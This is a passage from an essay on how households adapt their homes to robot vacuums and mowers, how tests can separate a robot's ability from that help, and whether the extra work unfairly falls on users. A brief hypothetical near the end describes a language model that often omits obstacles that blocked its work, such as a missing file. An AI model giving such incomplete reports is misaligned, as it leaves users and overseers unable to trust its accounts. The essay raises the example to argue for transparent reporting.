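The robot can learn almost nothing from the folded rugs, because people would have folded them in either case. A robot that ignores its own effect on the household ends up with a belief more than three times too high.

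The error grows if the robot treats each run as new evidence. After three runs with the rugs folded, the first calculation gives a belief of more than 0.99, while the second gives 0.26. Even 0.26 is slightly too high, because a person who folds the rugs on Monday folds them again on Tuesday largely out of habit, so the second run adds little new evidence.

Shah and colleagues assume that the person arranged the home before the robot was there. This is reasonable for a robot's first day in a home that nobody has prepared. But some of the Lausanne households cleared the floor before the first run, so a robot inspecting those rooms would have found them already changed for it. This mistake may get worse the longer the robot assumes that things have been this way. Shah and colleagues found that a longer assumed history gave the robot stronger evidence about what to avoid, since a vase that has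 survived longer is more likely to matter to somebody. A robot that assumed the rugs had been folded for months could become just as sure that it should never put them back.

The robot could remedy this by looking at the room at other times. Suppose people who like rugs have unfolded them by evening with probability 0.9, and people who dislike rugs have done so with probability 0.1. A robot with the correct belief of 0.22 should lower it to about 0.03 if it then sees the rugs on the floor in the evening. But a robot vacuum mostly sees the home while it is cleaning, when people have just prepared the floor for it.

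The robot also needs a good model of why people do things. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) described how to infer people's preferences together with their beliefs and biases, since someone with a false belief may act against their own preferences. For example, an owner might replace an old Roomba with a model that handles rugs well but keep folding the rugs because they wrongly believe the new robot can't handle them either. To interpret a folded rug correctly, the robot would have to consider what the owner thinks it can do.

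*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits the method of Shah and colleagues into a more general theory, in which a robot treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options. If a person presses a button to reward or punish the robot, the two options are reward and punishment. When the robot looks at a home, the options are all the states the home could have been in, and each state stands for the histories that could have led to it.

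The owner chose a folded rug and a clean floor over an unfolded rug and a stuck robot, a choice that someone who loves rugs could easily make. The robot wrongly assumes that the owner chose a room with a folded rug over a room with a rug on the floor.

A vacuum cleaner that has learned something wrong about rugs could do little worse than clean them less carefully, but a robot with arms might put them in a cupboard. The Saros Z70 avoids this problem with slippers by having its owner mark on a map where they belong, which takes some work but means the robot doesn't have to infer it. The risk is greater for robots that learn from many homes at once, as 1X hopes NEO will. If early customers tidy up before an operator logs in, later robots may learn from rooms that are tidier than usual.

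### Does this hide anything besides clumsiness?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that preparing the home hides faults in what the robot was built to do. Households in the field studies mostly made changes because the robot was clumsy. Makers want to fix such capability failures as much as owners do, and they have made good progress.

The objection is right about most of the recorded cases, but not all of them:

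| What people do | What they are trying to prevent | Would a perfectly able robot with the same goals still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift cables, cut off tassels | Jams | No |
| Take out thresholds, close the bathroom door | The robot getting stuck | No |
| Clear up pet mess before a run | Mess all over the floor | Yes, if it counts the patch as floor to clean |
| Keep towels off the lawn | A shredded towel | Yes, if it counts the patch as grass to cut |
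| Put special feet on the speakers | Scratches | Possibly, if touching them lets it clean closer |
| Leave the room or pause the television | Noise and interruption | Yes, unless it is silent |

The last row has the best evidence, which comes from the pandemic. Most participants in the Danish study didn't want to see or hear their robot, and timed it to run mainly while they were out. When Covid-19 kept people at home, several participants told Schneiders and colleagues that the robot now ran less often or annoyed them more. The robots were no noisier than before, but the households could no longer give them an empty home to clean. Schneiders and colleagues mention this only briefly and don't say how many people it affected, but it is close to an experiment in removing an accommodation. It exposed a fault the robots had all along, which is that they didn't adjust to whether anyone was trying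 to work.

If every owner had checked the house for pet mess before each run, the accidents that went viral in 2016 would not have happened, and makers would have had much less reason to build robots that recognise mess. They might have built them anyway, since cameras were improving for other reasons.

These examples are a minority, but they are the ones a maker is least likely to find in its records. A robot stops and reports an error when it jams on a cable, but if it vacuums through somebody's phone call, it still finishes the job and reports success.

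Preparing for a capability failure can also hide a specification failure. Parents who clear the whole floor because the robot might jam never find out what it would do with the things it could handle. Whether a crumpled sheet on a child's bedroom floor was rubbish or a drawing hardly mattered when the robot had no arm, but it matters for one that puts paper away, like the Saros Z70. As long as parents pick the paper up first, though, a maker could greatly improve the arm without having to decide which sheets the robot should leave alone.

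## How can a test separate the robot's ability from the household's help?

Testers can find out what a robot does with a drawing on the floor only if someone leaves a drawing there. Most tests of cleaning robots instead take place on a floor that the tester has arranged, or in homes whose owners tidy first, so the results depend on that help as well as on the robot. People who find helping the robot too much trouble also tend to drop out, which makes the robot look even better.

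### Two robots and ten minutes of tidying

Let *Y*(*r*, *a*) be how well robot *r* performs when a household gives it accommodation *a*. Performance could be the share of runs the robot finishes without a rescue, and accommodation could be the minutes of preparation before each run. Minutes leave out fixed changes and lowered expectations, but they are enough to show the difficulty, which is that *a* depends on *r*. People see what the robot can do and then decide how much to help, so a clumsy robot usually gets more help than a capable one.

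An *unprepared home* is one left as its occupants would keep it if they had no robot, so *a* is zero there. Suppose that two robots, A and B, perform like this:

| | Robot A | Robot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished in unprepared homes | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Preparation that households settle on | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Runs finished after that preparation | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

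A survey of settled owners would find the two robots about equally reliable. But over a year of daily runs, robot B finishes about four more runs than the other, and its owner spends about 49 fewer hours clearing the floor.

The tester can compare the robots at the same level of help:

*Y*(B, *a*) − *Y*(A, *a*)

or after each household has adapted to its own robot:

*Y*(B, *a*(B)) − *Y*(A, *a*(A))

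Statisticians call the difference at a fixed level of help a *controlled direct effect*, and the difference after everyone has adapted a *total effect*. To connect them, the tester needs to know how A would do with only two minutes of help. If it would finish 72 per cent of its runs, the total effect splits into two parts:

(96 − 72) + (72 − 95) = 24 − 23 = 1 point.

B's greater ability adds 24 points, but households do eight minutes less work per run, which takes away 23 of them and leaves a net gain of one point. Similarly, thermostats can keep two houses at 20 degrees even if one has no insulation, but that house will have a higher heating bill.

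Treating both robots alike does not solve the problem by itself. If B finishes 97 per cent of its runs after ten minutes of preparation, a tester who clears the floor that thoroughly for both robots will find a difference of only 2 points. The comparison is fair, but B gains little from most of the help. The measured difference between the same two robots is 30, 24 or 2 points, depending on how much the tester tidies.

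An owner might object that such a test is unrealistic, since people who buy a robot soon learn to pick up the cables. That is a good reason to measure performance after the household adapts too, provided the tester also reports how many minutes the household spends helping. A single ranking would not show that a robot with a powerful brush that jams on every cable could be the best choice for a household that always clears the floor and the worst for one that never does.

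### A better score from a smaller floor

People can also raise a robot's score by giving it less to do. Vaussard and colleagues spread flour, sand and wood shavings over test floors and weighed what each robot collected. Most of the seven robots picked up about 90 per cent on smooth concrete, but none reached 35 per cent on short-pile carpet.

Suppose that a quarter of a home's floor is carpet and the dirt lies evenly. The robot collects at most

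0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 35 ≈ 76 per cent

of it. If the owner rolls up the rugs and the tester counts only the floor that is left, the score rises to 90 per cent, although the robot is no better and somebody still has to clean the rugs. The tester should therefore measure against the floor that the household wanted cleaned before the robot came. The Atlanta researchers had a record of this in the plans that people coloured in at the first visit.

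### The households that drop out

One man in the Atlanta study gave up on his robot because he had to pick up clutter before each run. Any survey of current owners misses people like him, whose homes are probably among the harder ones for a robot to clean. Schneiders and colleagues recruited some of their Danish participants from Facebook groups for robot owners, where someone who had sold a robot after a month would have little reason to stay.

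Say that 100 households receive a robot. Sixty adapt to it, and it finishes 95 per cent of its runs in their homes. The other forty stop using it. A tester who studies only the sixty will report 95 per cent. If the robot would have finished 60 per cent of its runs in the other forty homes, the average for all 100 is

0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81 per cent.

If an unused robot counts as finishing nothing, the average is

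0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0 = 57 per cent.

The 81 per cent describes what the robot would do if everybody kept running it. If all the households planned the same number of runs, 57 per cent is the share of planned robot cleaning that gets done. Someone about to buy a robot doesn't know whether they will be among the forty, so the 57 per cent is probably more useful to them. It makes the robot look a little worse than it should, though, because people who stop using one still clean their floors with a vacuum cleaner.

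If a tester knows nothing about the forty homes, the robot might have finished anywhere from none to all of its runs there, so its average across all 100 homes is between 57 and 97 per cent. That range is too wide to help a buyer much, but visiting even a few of the forty would narrow it.

Counting runs instead of households hides the problem even when the data include every household. Suppose each of the sixty households runs its robot 180 times in six months, while each of the forty tries it five times, sees it finish three runs and stops using it. The maker's records then contain 11,000 runs, of which 10,380, or 94 per cent, finished. The rate for the sixty households alone would be 95 per cent.

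### Does adapting make people keep the robot?

Bauwens and Fink (2012) report in *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* that the three Lausanne households that adopted the robot either had a home that already suited it or changed the home until it did. The man with the coffee table spent a whole Sunday afternoon fixing his Wi-Fi box to the wall so the robot would not get tangled in the cables, and he also rearranged all the furniture in his living room. Bauwens and Fink write that none of the sceptics or rejecters did anything similar. That claim is slightly too strong, because the woman who cleared away two years of magazines was an occasional user who later stopped, but the difference between the groups is still large.

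Adapting the home to a robot may lead people to keep it, but people who have already decided to keep it also have more reason to adapt the home. The timing doesn't show which came first, because Bauwens and Fink could sort the households into their three groups after two weeks, and Fink and colleagues report that people made most of their changes during those same two weeks.

Something else may also have caused both. In one family, the father said on the first day that the robot could never match an ordinary vacuum cleaner because "it does not have as many watts". The family never really adopted it. Another participant kept piles of books and her own sculptures on the floor, and saw no reason to give up being surrounded by art for a vacuum cleaner. Her taste made her home hard for the robot to clean and made her unwilling to rearrange it.

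All three explanations probably hold to some extent. The man with the Wi-Fi box had often come home to a stuck robot, and it is hard to believe he would have run it every day if that had continued. But many people would have given up before the Sunday afternoon. A maker might consider sending someone to fit cable covers for new customers. These visits would keep more robots in use if adapting leads to adoption, but would do little for people who had already made up their minds.

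Asking owners whether the robot is easy to use reveals little about how much they help it. In Lausanne, the average rating for ease of use was 5.6 out of 7 before people had seen the robot, rose to 6.3 and ended at 6.1, yet six of the nine households did not adopt it. Even those who rejected the robot gave it an average of 5.9, against 6.7 from those who adopted it. People were probably thinking of pressing the start button rather than moving the chairs beforehand. The only thing they said they would change was how to empty the bin.

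Ratings of usefulness separated the groups better. Adopters gave an average of 6.1, occasional users 4.6 and rejecters 3.9. These numbers are rough because few people supplied ratings and family members filled in the form in front of one another. Still, a company that asked its customers only about ease of use could get excellent ratings for a robot that most of them would soon stop using.

### Tests in furnished rooms

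The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard for testing robot vacuum cleaners. IEC's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020) sets out how to measure performance but does not require any particular result. IEC's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2022), which combines the standard with a later amendment, has the same scope.

Some of the tests measure cleaning. The tester puts the robot into a special mode that makes it drive in a straight line over dust, debris or fibres. Others measure mobility, including the narrowest gap the robot can pass through, the lowest furniture it can get under and the highest threshold it can cross. For the coverage test, the robot starts from set positions in a furnished room. The furnishings include curtains, a mirror, a clock and a hanging lamp, presumably because some robots navigate with a camera.

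The tester prepares everything and keeps the dimensions within a permitted error. This lets two laboratories get the same result for the same robot, which would be almost impossible in two family homes. A household can also use the mobility tests to see how much it would have to change. A Danish owner could have compared the lowest height the robot can pass under with the gap under the couch before ordering new couch legs.

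But the standard has no tests for loose cables, socks or pet mess, and none that measures how long a person spends preparing the floor. Robots A and B could score equally well in the furnished room because the laboratory has already tidied it. The results also allow comparisons only between robots, so a household can't use them to find out whether a robot would leave it with less work than an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

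A newer IEC standard for other household robots, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), comes closer. It adds tests of how robots avoid obstacles, cope with different lighting and drive over a cable. But it excludes robots that clean floors, and it covers only robots on wheels or tracks, which rules out a walking robot such as NEO. The IEC arranged the methods so that other standards could reuse them, and the cable test would be an obvious one to borrow for robot vacuum cleaners.

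Vaussard and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of the two settings because they combined laboratory tests with a field study. In the mock flat, they ran each of the seven robots between five and eleven times and filmed it from above until it returned to its dock or its battery ran out. At about the same time, they followed the nine Lausanne households. But the households had two Roomba models that were not among the seven. Both moved at random, while four of the laboratory robots made maps. The difference between the two sets of results therefore does not measure how much the households' help contributed.

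The pairing did show that people can make a robot perform worse. One mother left her Roomba in a spacious living room for five minutes, carried it to another room, and then found that the living room wasn't clean. Her accommodation was negative, since she gave the robot less time than it needed. The laboratory let every robot finish, so its final coverage figures understate the advantage that a faster robot would have in her home.

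The small number of runs also limits what the laboratory results can show. One robot reached the awkward spot beside the sofa in all eleven of its runs, but a robot that missed the spot almost one time in four would still have about a 5 per cent chance of reaching it in all eleven.

### Simulated houses and unfamiliar homes

Robots that tidy, wash up or fold clothes need different tests. *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a benchmark from Stanford University, contains 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator. Each activity has a written description of the starting conditions and what must be true at the end, which makes the preparation unusually clear. If a cup starts on the table, every robot finds it there, and nobody can move a chair out of the way during the run.

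The organisers of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge chose 50 of these activities and supplied 10,000 demonstrations of people controlling the robot. The winning entry scored about 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. That result is a year old and robots are improving quickly, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now. The demonstrations were also a form of help, though the organisers provided them before the test began. A simulator has no occupants, so it can't show how much tidying a family would do to raise the robot's score or whether they would give up.

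In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, tested wheeled robots with two arms in real homes that were not in their training data. The robots did jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. Testing in a new home means the robot can't rely on having practised in that kitchen, but people can still help it on the day, for example by setting dishes out within reach instead of leaving them under a newspaper. The score therefore means more if the researchers photograph the room as they found it and again just before the robot starts.

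Later in 2025, the company reported that a robot running its π*0.6 model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The report is useful because it gives the length of time the robot worked by itself. During training, people had taken control to correct the model's mistakes, but they had finished before the two hours began. A household would also want to know who brought the laundry and whether anyone had to turn the sleeves the right way out.

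### A trial that counts the help

A trial of cleaning robots could combine the control of the laboratory with the conditions of a home:

1. Before any robot arrives, researchers record how each household keeps its floors and which areas it wants cleaned.
2. They run each robot on the floor as they find it, with a fixed rule for when anyone may step in.
3. They give each household one of the robots by lottery and log the preparation and rescues that follow.
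4. In some weeks, they also decide by lottery how much the household prepares.
5. They follow every household for at least six months, including those that stop using the robot.

Researchers have to record the state of the home before the family starts adapting it to the robot, because they can't reconstruct it once the family has removed thresholds or got into the habit of lifting cables. People also tidy for visitors, so asking for photographs of the floor at random times over a week would probably give a more accurate picture than an announced visit.

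Before a run in an unprepared home, researchers should still remove medicines and lit candles, and record this as preparation. They should also treat every rescue alike, for example by leaving a stopped robot alone for five minutes, then freeing it and counting the run as unfinished. Otherwise a researcher who nudges the robot off a cable could make a failed run count as a success.

Such runs are also an efficient way to compare robots. To have four chances in five of detecting the difference between 60 and 90 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a tester needs about 30 runs of each robot. Detecting the difference between 95 and 96 per cent after preparation takes about 6,700 of each. These numbers assume that the runs are independent. Thirty runs in one flat would mostly show how the robots handle that flat, so the tester should spread them over many homes.

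Logging will be harder. Sung and colleagues planned for people in Atlanta to record their experiences with a disposable camera or a scrapbook. After four households, only one person had recorded anything, and that was in her own diary. The researchers dropped the plan and asked people to email them when something unusual happened, and seven did. Such emails can capture events like a broken mirror but would miss most of the rug-folding, since people don't write to a researcher about something they do every day.

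The Lausanne households kept diaries for limited periods, such as the ten days before a visit, and recorded 634 cleaning tasks. Such short periods seem more realistic than six months of continuous logging. The robot could record its own stops, and people would need to note only the minutes they spent on it. Fink and colleagues suspected that the study itself had made people vacuum more at first, so an occasional unannounced question by text message would be a useful check.

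Sung and colleagues left the Roombas unmodified, partly so that nobody would confuse their changes with the product. When one participant's robot broke down, the researchers asked her to try to fix it herself first. She was disabled and busy, and didn't know where the manual was. She replied angrily that they must have given everyone a robot "preprogrammed to fail". It would have been much harder to convince her otherwise if they had altered the machines.

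The lottery for preparation is necessary because messy homes tend to get more preparation. A tidy couple might spend one minute before each run and have the robot finish 97 per cent of its runs, while a family with three small children might spend ten minutes and have it finish 90 per cent. A researcher who compared the two homes would conclude that preparation makes the robot worse. If a lottery decides which weeks the family prepares, the researcher can compare the robot's results in the same home with and without preparation.

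Some people will ignore the lottery. A parent who has agreed to leave the floor alone may still pick up a favourite toy, and it would be unreasonable to stop them. Researchers should compare the weeks according to what the lottery assigned and report how much preparation people actually did. People won't want fixed changes, such as removing a threshold, reversed every fortnight, so researchers could instead offer ramps, cable covers and furniture legs to a randomly chosen half of the households.

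That offer would also test whether adapting the home leads people to keep the robot. If households given free cable covers are more likely than the others to still be using their robots after six months, the covers probably helped. The result might not apply to people who fit their own covers, because having put time into a robot may make them more reluctant to give it up.

Six months is a sensible minimum for a trial. After only two months, researchers would have counted as satisfied the Atlanta household that gave up after five months of breakdowns. Fink and colleagues set a good example by collecting data from every household throughout the study, including those that had stopped using the robot. One family moved abroad after five months and missed the last visit. Researchers should record why a household drops out, since moving for work is weaker evidence about the robot than getting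 tired of lifting chairs.

People who have stopped using the robot may be embarrassed to admit it. Sung and colleagues found that people who rarely used the robot tended to say they had used it but gave few details, so the researchers tactfully asked when it made sounds. Regular users could describe the sounds for starting, stopping and a low battery, while some infrequent users didn't know it made any. When a household does stop, researchers could ask to run the robot there a few more times without preparation, which would replace the assumed 60 per cent in the earlier example with a measurement.

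### Results with and without help

A report on such a trial could give most buyers what they need in a few figures. For example, robot A might have finished 60 per cent of its runs with no preparation and 95 per cent after ten minutes of preparation, and 40 of 100 households might have stopped using it after six months.

Developers of language models could report their results in the same way. A new model might often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file, and extra instructions from the developer might make these omissions much rarer. Publishing the results with and without the instructions would show readers the fault and how much the instructions reduce it. If the developer published only the results with the instructions, someone using the model without them would have no warning.

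The instructions in this example play the same part as accommodation in *Y*(*r*, *a*), although the developer, not the user, supplies them. They also take much less effort to repeat, because the developer can write them once and add them to every task, whereas the owner of robot A has to spend another ten minutes tomorrow. A report on a household robot should therefore include, with each result, how much help the robot received and who provided it.

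## Has the work of alignment been passed to the user, and is that unfair?

In the invented trial, robot A finishes 95 per cent of its runs only because somebody spends ten minutes clearing the floor each time. A critic might say that this unpaid work belongs to the company that made the robot, because the company sells a machine that works unaided in only some homes and leaves buyers in the other homes to do the rest themselves.

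The field studies show that people in Atlanta, Lausanne and Denmark did make up for what the robots lacked. But "passed to the user" suggests that the maker had the work first, and iRobot never had to lift cables in customers' homes. It chose among designs, some of which leave more work for the household than others. A company can make that choice for good reasons or without considering the household at all, so whether the result is unfair needs a separate argument.

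### Fitting the surroundings to the machine

*What the struggle to automate housework tells us* (Leslie, 2018) describes how the anthropologist Lucy Suchman came to study machines. In 1979, customers couldn't work Xerox's new photocopier, even though it had a big green button to show them what to press. Suchman, then a student at the company's research centre in California, filmed two men failing to make double-sided copies. The executives scoffed at the men, blaming them for a fault in the design, until she pointed out that both were computer scientists and that one had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

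In Leslie's paraphrase, Suchman has since noticed that when machines can't work in human surroundings, people often end up redesigning the surroundings to fit the machines. A factory assembly line is one example. Leslie adds that if self-driving cars can't drive on country roads, somebody will have to build new highways for them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls adapting an environment to a robot *enveloping*. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) points out that a dishwasher comes with its envelope, and factories build envelopes around their robots. He argues that enveloping has since spread almost everywhere, and that driverless vehicles were finding their way more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because they had become intelligent. He sees a risk that technologies will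 "constrain us to adjust to them". He thinks people can tolerate this when it doesn't matter much, or when it is temporary and a better design is on the way.

A dishwasher's maker builds the watertight box it works in, and the buyer pays for that box as part of the price. A robot vacuum cleaner comes without a box, so the household has to adapt its own floor to suit the robot. Lifting cables off the floor fits Floridi's idea of a temporary arrangement, since the owner can stop as soon as a better robot arrives, but removing a threshold fits it less well because it is harder to undo.

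### Should pedestrians change for cars?

The argument over who should adapt became heated in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the car's sensors had detected her, but its software had dismissed the data as a probable false alarm.

Soon afterwards, a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who was promoting the self-driving company Drive.ai, whether self-driving cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the person was in a crosswalk. But he said companies should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for such cases.

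In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Rodney Brooks quoted these remarks and pretended not to believe that Ng had made them. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, had experience with machines that need help from the people around them. He objected that every bystander would have to learn to behave differently to accommodate imperfect cars. If people were willing to do that, he wrote, they could start today and prevent many of the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads without any self-driving cars. He also pointed out that the people who would have to change were not the ones buying the cars.

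Ng's own writing is milder than the interview, in which the phrase about "training bystanders" is the reporter's summary. In *Self-driving cars are here*, Ng announces a Drive.ai service in Frisco, Texas, and calls safety the responsibility of every self-driving company. Drive.ai painted its cars bright orange so that people would recognise them, and fitted screens to show pedestrians what a car was about to do. Because no car could reliably read a construction worker's hand signals, the company kept to a limited area where workers could contact its staff instead. Ng does ask local people to be considerate of the cars, and promises "community-wide education and training programs", so the reporter did not invent the idea.

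Ng had made a similar case earlier in an essay with a colleague at the Chinese company Baidu. According to long extracts in Highways Magazine, they wanted "modest changes" to the roads, such as wireless beacons for construction workers. They compared self-driving cars to trains, which people have learned not to stand in front of. The blog post *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* says the media read the essay as demanding much more than it did.

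Brooks is also less absolute than his post suggests. He wrote in the comments that cities and people will have to adapt, but that this will take decades. He mainly objected that the industry had promised cars that would soon fit into existing streets and was now changing the promise. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, likewise told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts". Uber and Waymo told the newspaper that they wanted their cars to handle the world as it is. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities where people still jaywalk, but only in areas it has mapped in advance.

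People can also forget that they ever adapted. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, largely to head off speed limits. A century later, "don't jaywalk" sounds like common sense. But Brooks's earlier essay in IEEE Spectrum, *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, describes a neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where people still expect to cross anywhere and use eye contact with drivers to settle who goes first. They would lose that freedom if they had to walk to a crosswalk to suit a car.

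Those pedestrians don't get a ride, and they can avoid the cars only by staying off the street. But an owner who lifts a cable for a cleaning robot usually gets a clean floor in return and can switch the machine off.

### Four tests

Work can move from a maker to a buyer without any unfairness. People who buy flat-pack furniture assemble it themselves, but they know this beforehand and pay less. Four questions help to distinguish a fair shift from an unfair one:

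1. *Could the maker have prevented the problem more cheaply?* The household's time counts as a cost here, even though nobody sends a bill for it.
2. *Did the maker tell the buyer?* The buyer needs to know before paying, and needs to know roughly how much work to expect.
3. *Does the person who does the work get the benefit?*
4. *Can the household refuse without losing the product's use?*

They give different answers for cables, door thresholds and the tree stump that one Norwegian family had ground out for its robot mower:

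| | Cables | Thresholds | Tree stump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker could prevent it more cheaply | Not in 2007, often now | Depends on how many homes have high ones | Probably not |
| Maker told the buyer | Yes, but seldom how often | Usually, by stating a climbing height | About steep slopes, not about the work |
| Worker benefits | Usually | Usually | Yes, but lost a stump she may have liked |
| Household can refuse | Hardly, with an early robot | Yes, by carrying the robot | Yes, by mowing the slope by hand |

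Whether it makes more sense for the maker or the household to deal with cables depends on what the household would otherwise do. If lifting them takes a minute a day and the robot lasts four years, the household spends 4 × 365 minutes, or about 24 hours, on the task. A camera that recognises cables and adds $100 to the price would then cost around $4 for each hour saved, which most people would find cheap. But if the household could clip the cables to the wall once, in two hours and with $20 worth of clips, the camera would cost $80 more than the clips and save only two hours. That is $40 an hour, and many people would rather buy the clips.

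These prices are invented. In 2007 no maker could have put reliable cable recognition into an affordable vacuum cleaner, so the early Roomba does well on the first test. A new robot that still jams on every cord does worse. A very cheap new robot may still be fair if the buyer knows what the maker left out to keep the price low.

Many buyers don't know how much work a robot will require of them. Dreame's manuals tell owners to remove cables, but people usually read a manual after they have paid. Schneiders and colleagues report that most of the Danish households knew before buying that a robot would need some setting up, but some were surprised by how often they had to do the extra jobs. A buyer has more reason to complain when a robot advertised as having "perfect obstacle avoidance" runs over its own dock's cord, because the maker told them the opposite of what they needed to know.

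Refusing to adapt to the robot has become easier too. The man in Atlanta who didn't want to clear wires off his floor had to give up the robot. An owner today can draw a no-go zone around the desk and have the robot clean the rest of the floor.

Makers have a better case for leaving door thresholds to the user. If a climbing mechanism adds $100 to every robot but only one home in five needs it, buyers together spend $500 for each home it helps. Removing a few door sills may well cost less. A maker can instead sell a climbing model separately, as several now do, and let each household decide which option is cheaper. Tenants have a harder choice, because they may not be allowed to remove the sills.

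A buyer can measure a threshold before choosing a robot, although Vacuum Wars found that some robots don't climb as high as their makers advertise. The Danish owners who removed their thresholds benefited from the change themselves, and the others could keep theirs and sometimes carry the robot over them.

Removing the tree stump is the easiest change for the maker to defend, but also the one an owner is most likely to regret. Verne knew that her garden was steeper than the manufacturer advised, and grinding out one stump must have cost far less than redesigning the mower. But the owner in the very similar account from Oslo had found her stump charming and was later a little sorry to have lost it, and she could not put it back. The tests don't count that loss because they compare costs at the time of the decision.

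### The case for the makers

Dishwashers and cars also require people to adapt. A dishwasher needs plumbing, and somebody has to scrape the plates, stack them the right way round and keep the wooden spoons out. Cars required garages, driving lessons and a new rule about crossing the street. Few people think the dishwasher's maker has passed its work on to them, because loading the machine is so much easier than washing up. Robot owners who find picking up socks easier than vacuuming have no more reason to complain than dishwasher owners do.

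Calling the user's work "unpaid" also ignores the robot's lower price. A robot that needed no help in any home would cost more, and tidy people would pay for abilities they never used. The household also knows things about its home that the engineer can't. It only has to deal with one lamp and one awkward rug, while the engineer has to prepare for every lamp and rug on the market. Five minutes with a cable clip can therefore be a better solution than a year of software development.

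Many owners wanted the changes anyway, like the woman in Lausanne who was glad to be rid of her magazines. Most participants in Denmark told Schneiders and colleagues they were willing to adapt their surroundings. One replaced the grass in front of the house with stones and the grass at the side with tiles, to avoid ever needing the hand mower again. It would be odd to say that the mower's maker had taken advantage of this person.

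Finally, makers compete, and a company whose robot needs constant help risks losing customers to one whose robot doesn't. Since the Atlanta study, makers have added mapping, obstacle avoidance and climbing, without anyone first having to prove that it was unfair to leave users to lift cables.

This is a good defence of most of what the Danish owners did. They chose their machines, generally knew they would have to do some work, and liked the result.

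### People who gave up, and people who never chose

Most of the Danish owners had kept their robots, unlike several households in Atlanta and Lausanne. Verne warned that people may reject a robot if the new tasks demand too much of them, and Schneiders and colleagues did not rule this out.

The Atlanta and Lausanne households got their robots for free, so they lost no money by giving up on them. Someone who has paid several hundred dollars either loses that money or keeps moving the chairs so as not to have wasted it. Competition protects buyers only if disappointed ones return the robot or warn others, and a household that puts the robot in a cupboard and blames its own clutter does neither.

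Still, people can at least put a robot in a cupboard. A pedestrian can't do that with somebody else's car.

Irreversible changes are harder to defend by pointing to willing owners, because people may agree to a change and later regret it. All 13 Danish households with a robot mower changed the garden at least a little. Some sank a trampoline into the ground, and others removed flower beds. A later mower might be able to steer around a flower bed, but the old one would already be gone. Lifting a cable every morning for four years takes much longer than digging up a bed, but it has no lasting effect once the owner stops. Some permanent changes are improvements. A home without thresholds is easier to cross with a pram or a walking frame, and it suits any maker's robot equally well.

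People who didn't choose the robot may have the strongest complaint. In some Danish homes, the family stopped leaving things on the floor. A child who wants to keep a half-built castle there overnight gives up more than the parent who bought the robot, and probably cares less about dust. Hired cleaners and visiting relatives have no say either. All of these people are more like Brooks's bystanders than customers, although the child benefits from the clean floor.

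Much of this unfairness arises within the family, so it doesn't necessarily mean the maker has wronged the child. A family that gets a dog may divide the walks just as unevenly, and nobody blames the breeder. But the maker is partly responsible if the design makes the division worse, for example by tying the robot to one person's phone.

People can also be willing to adapt without thinking the division of work is right. Several of the Danish households had accepted the arrangement but told the researchers they wanted the robot to adapt more to them, so that they wouldn't have to leave the room or pause the television when it started.

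The claim that makers have unfairly passed work to users is therefore too broad. It holds best when the work recurs, buyers discover it only after paying, and the maker could by then have removed it with less effort than the household spends on it.

### Prompts and instruction files

People who use language models adapt mostly by changing what they write. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this matters with image generators, which also take written requests. In December 2023, they randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked each person to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts.

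People using the newer model got closer to the picture. The researchers then ran the requests written for the older model through the newer one, which gave 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing differently for the newer model. Users' adaptation therefore nearly doubled the newer model's advantage, whereas in the earlier example with robots A and B, households did less for the better robot and so cancelled most of its advantage.

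In the other version of DALL-E 3, a language model silently rewrote each request, which erased 58 per cent of the improvement. A maker that takes over the user's work can therefore make the results worse if it misjudges what the user wants. However, the models are now three years old, and the participants had an exact picture to match. Someone with only a vague idea might welcome the detail that rewriting adds.

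Programmers do something closer to preparing a home. Many now use coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, and they keep a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 such files and found that people maintain them through frequent small additions. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 practitioners, and 78 per cent said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, much as the man in Lausanne dealt with one obstacle after another. But in the projects' records, most changes added or enriched background information. People may remember correcting mistakes better than they remember making other changes.

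The work seems to help in some ways. Cai and colleagues checked 160 rule changes and found that compliance with the rules rose from 49 to 72 per cent afterwards. But the evidence on whether instruction files help agents overall is mixed, so some programmers may be doing work their agents don't need. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which the files made agents faster, while *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites one in which they tended to make agents less successful and raised costs by over 20 per cent.

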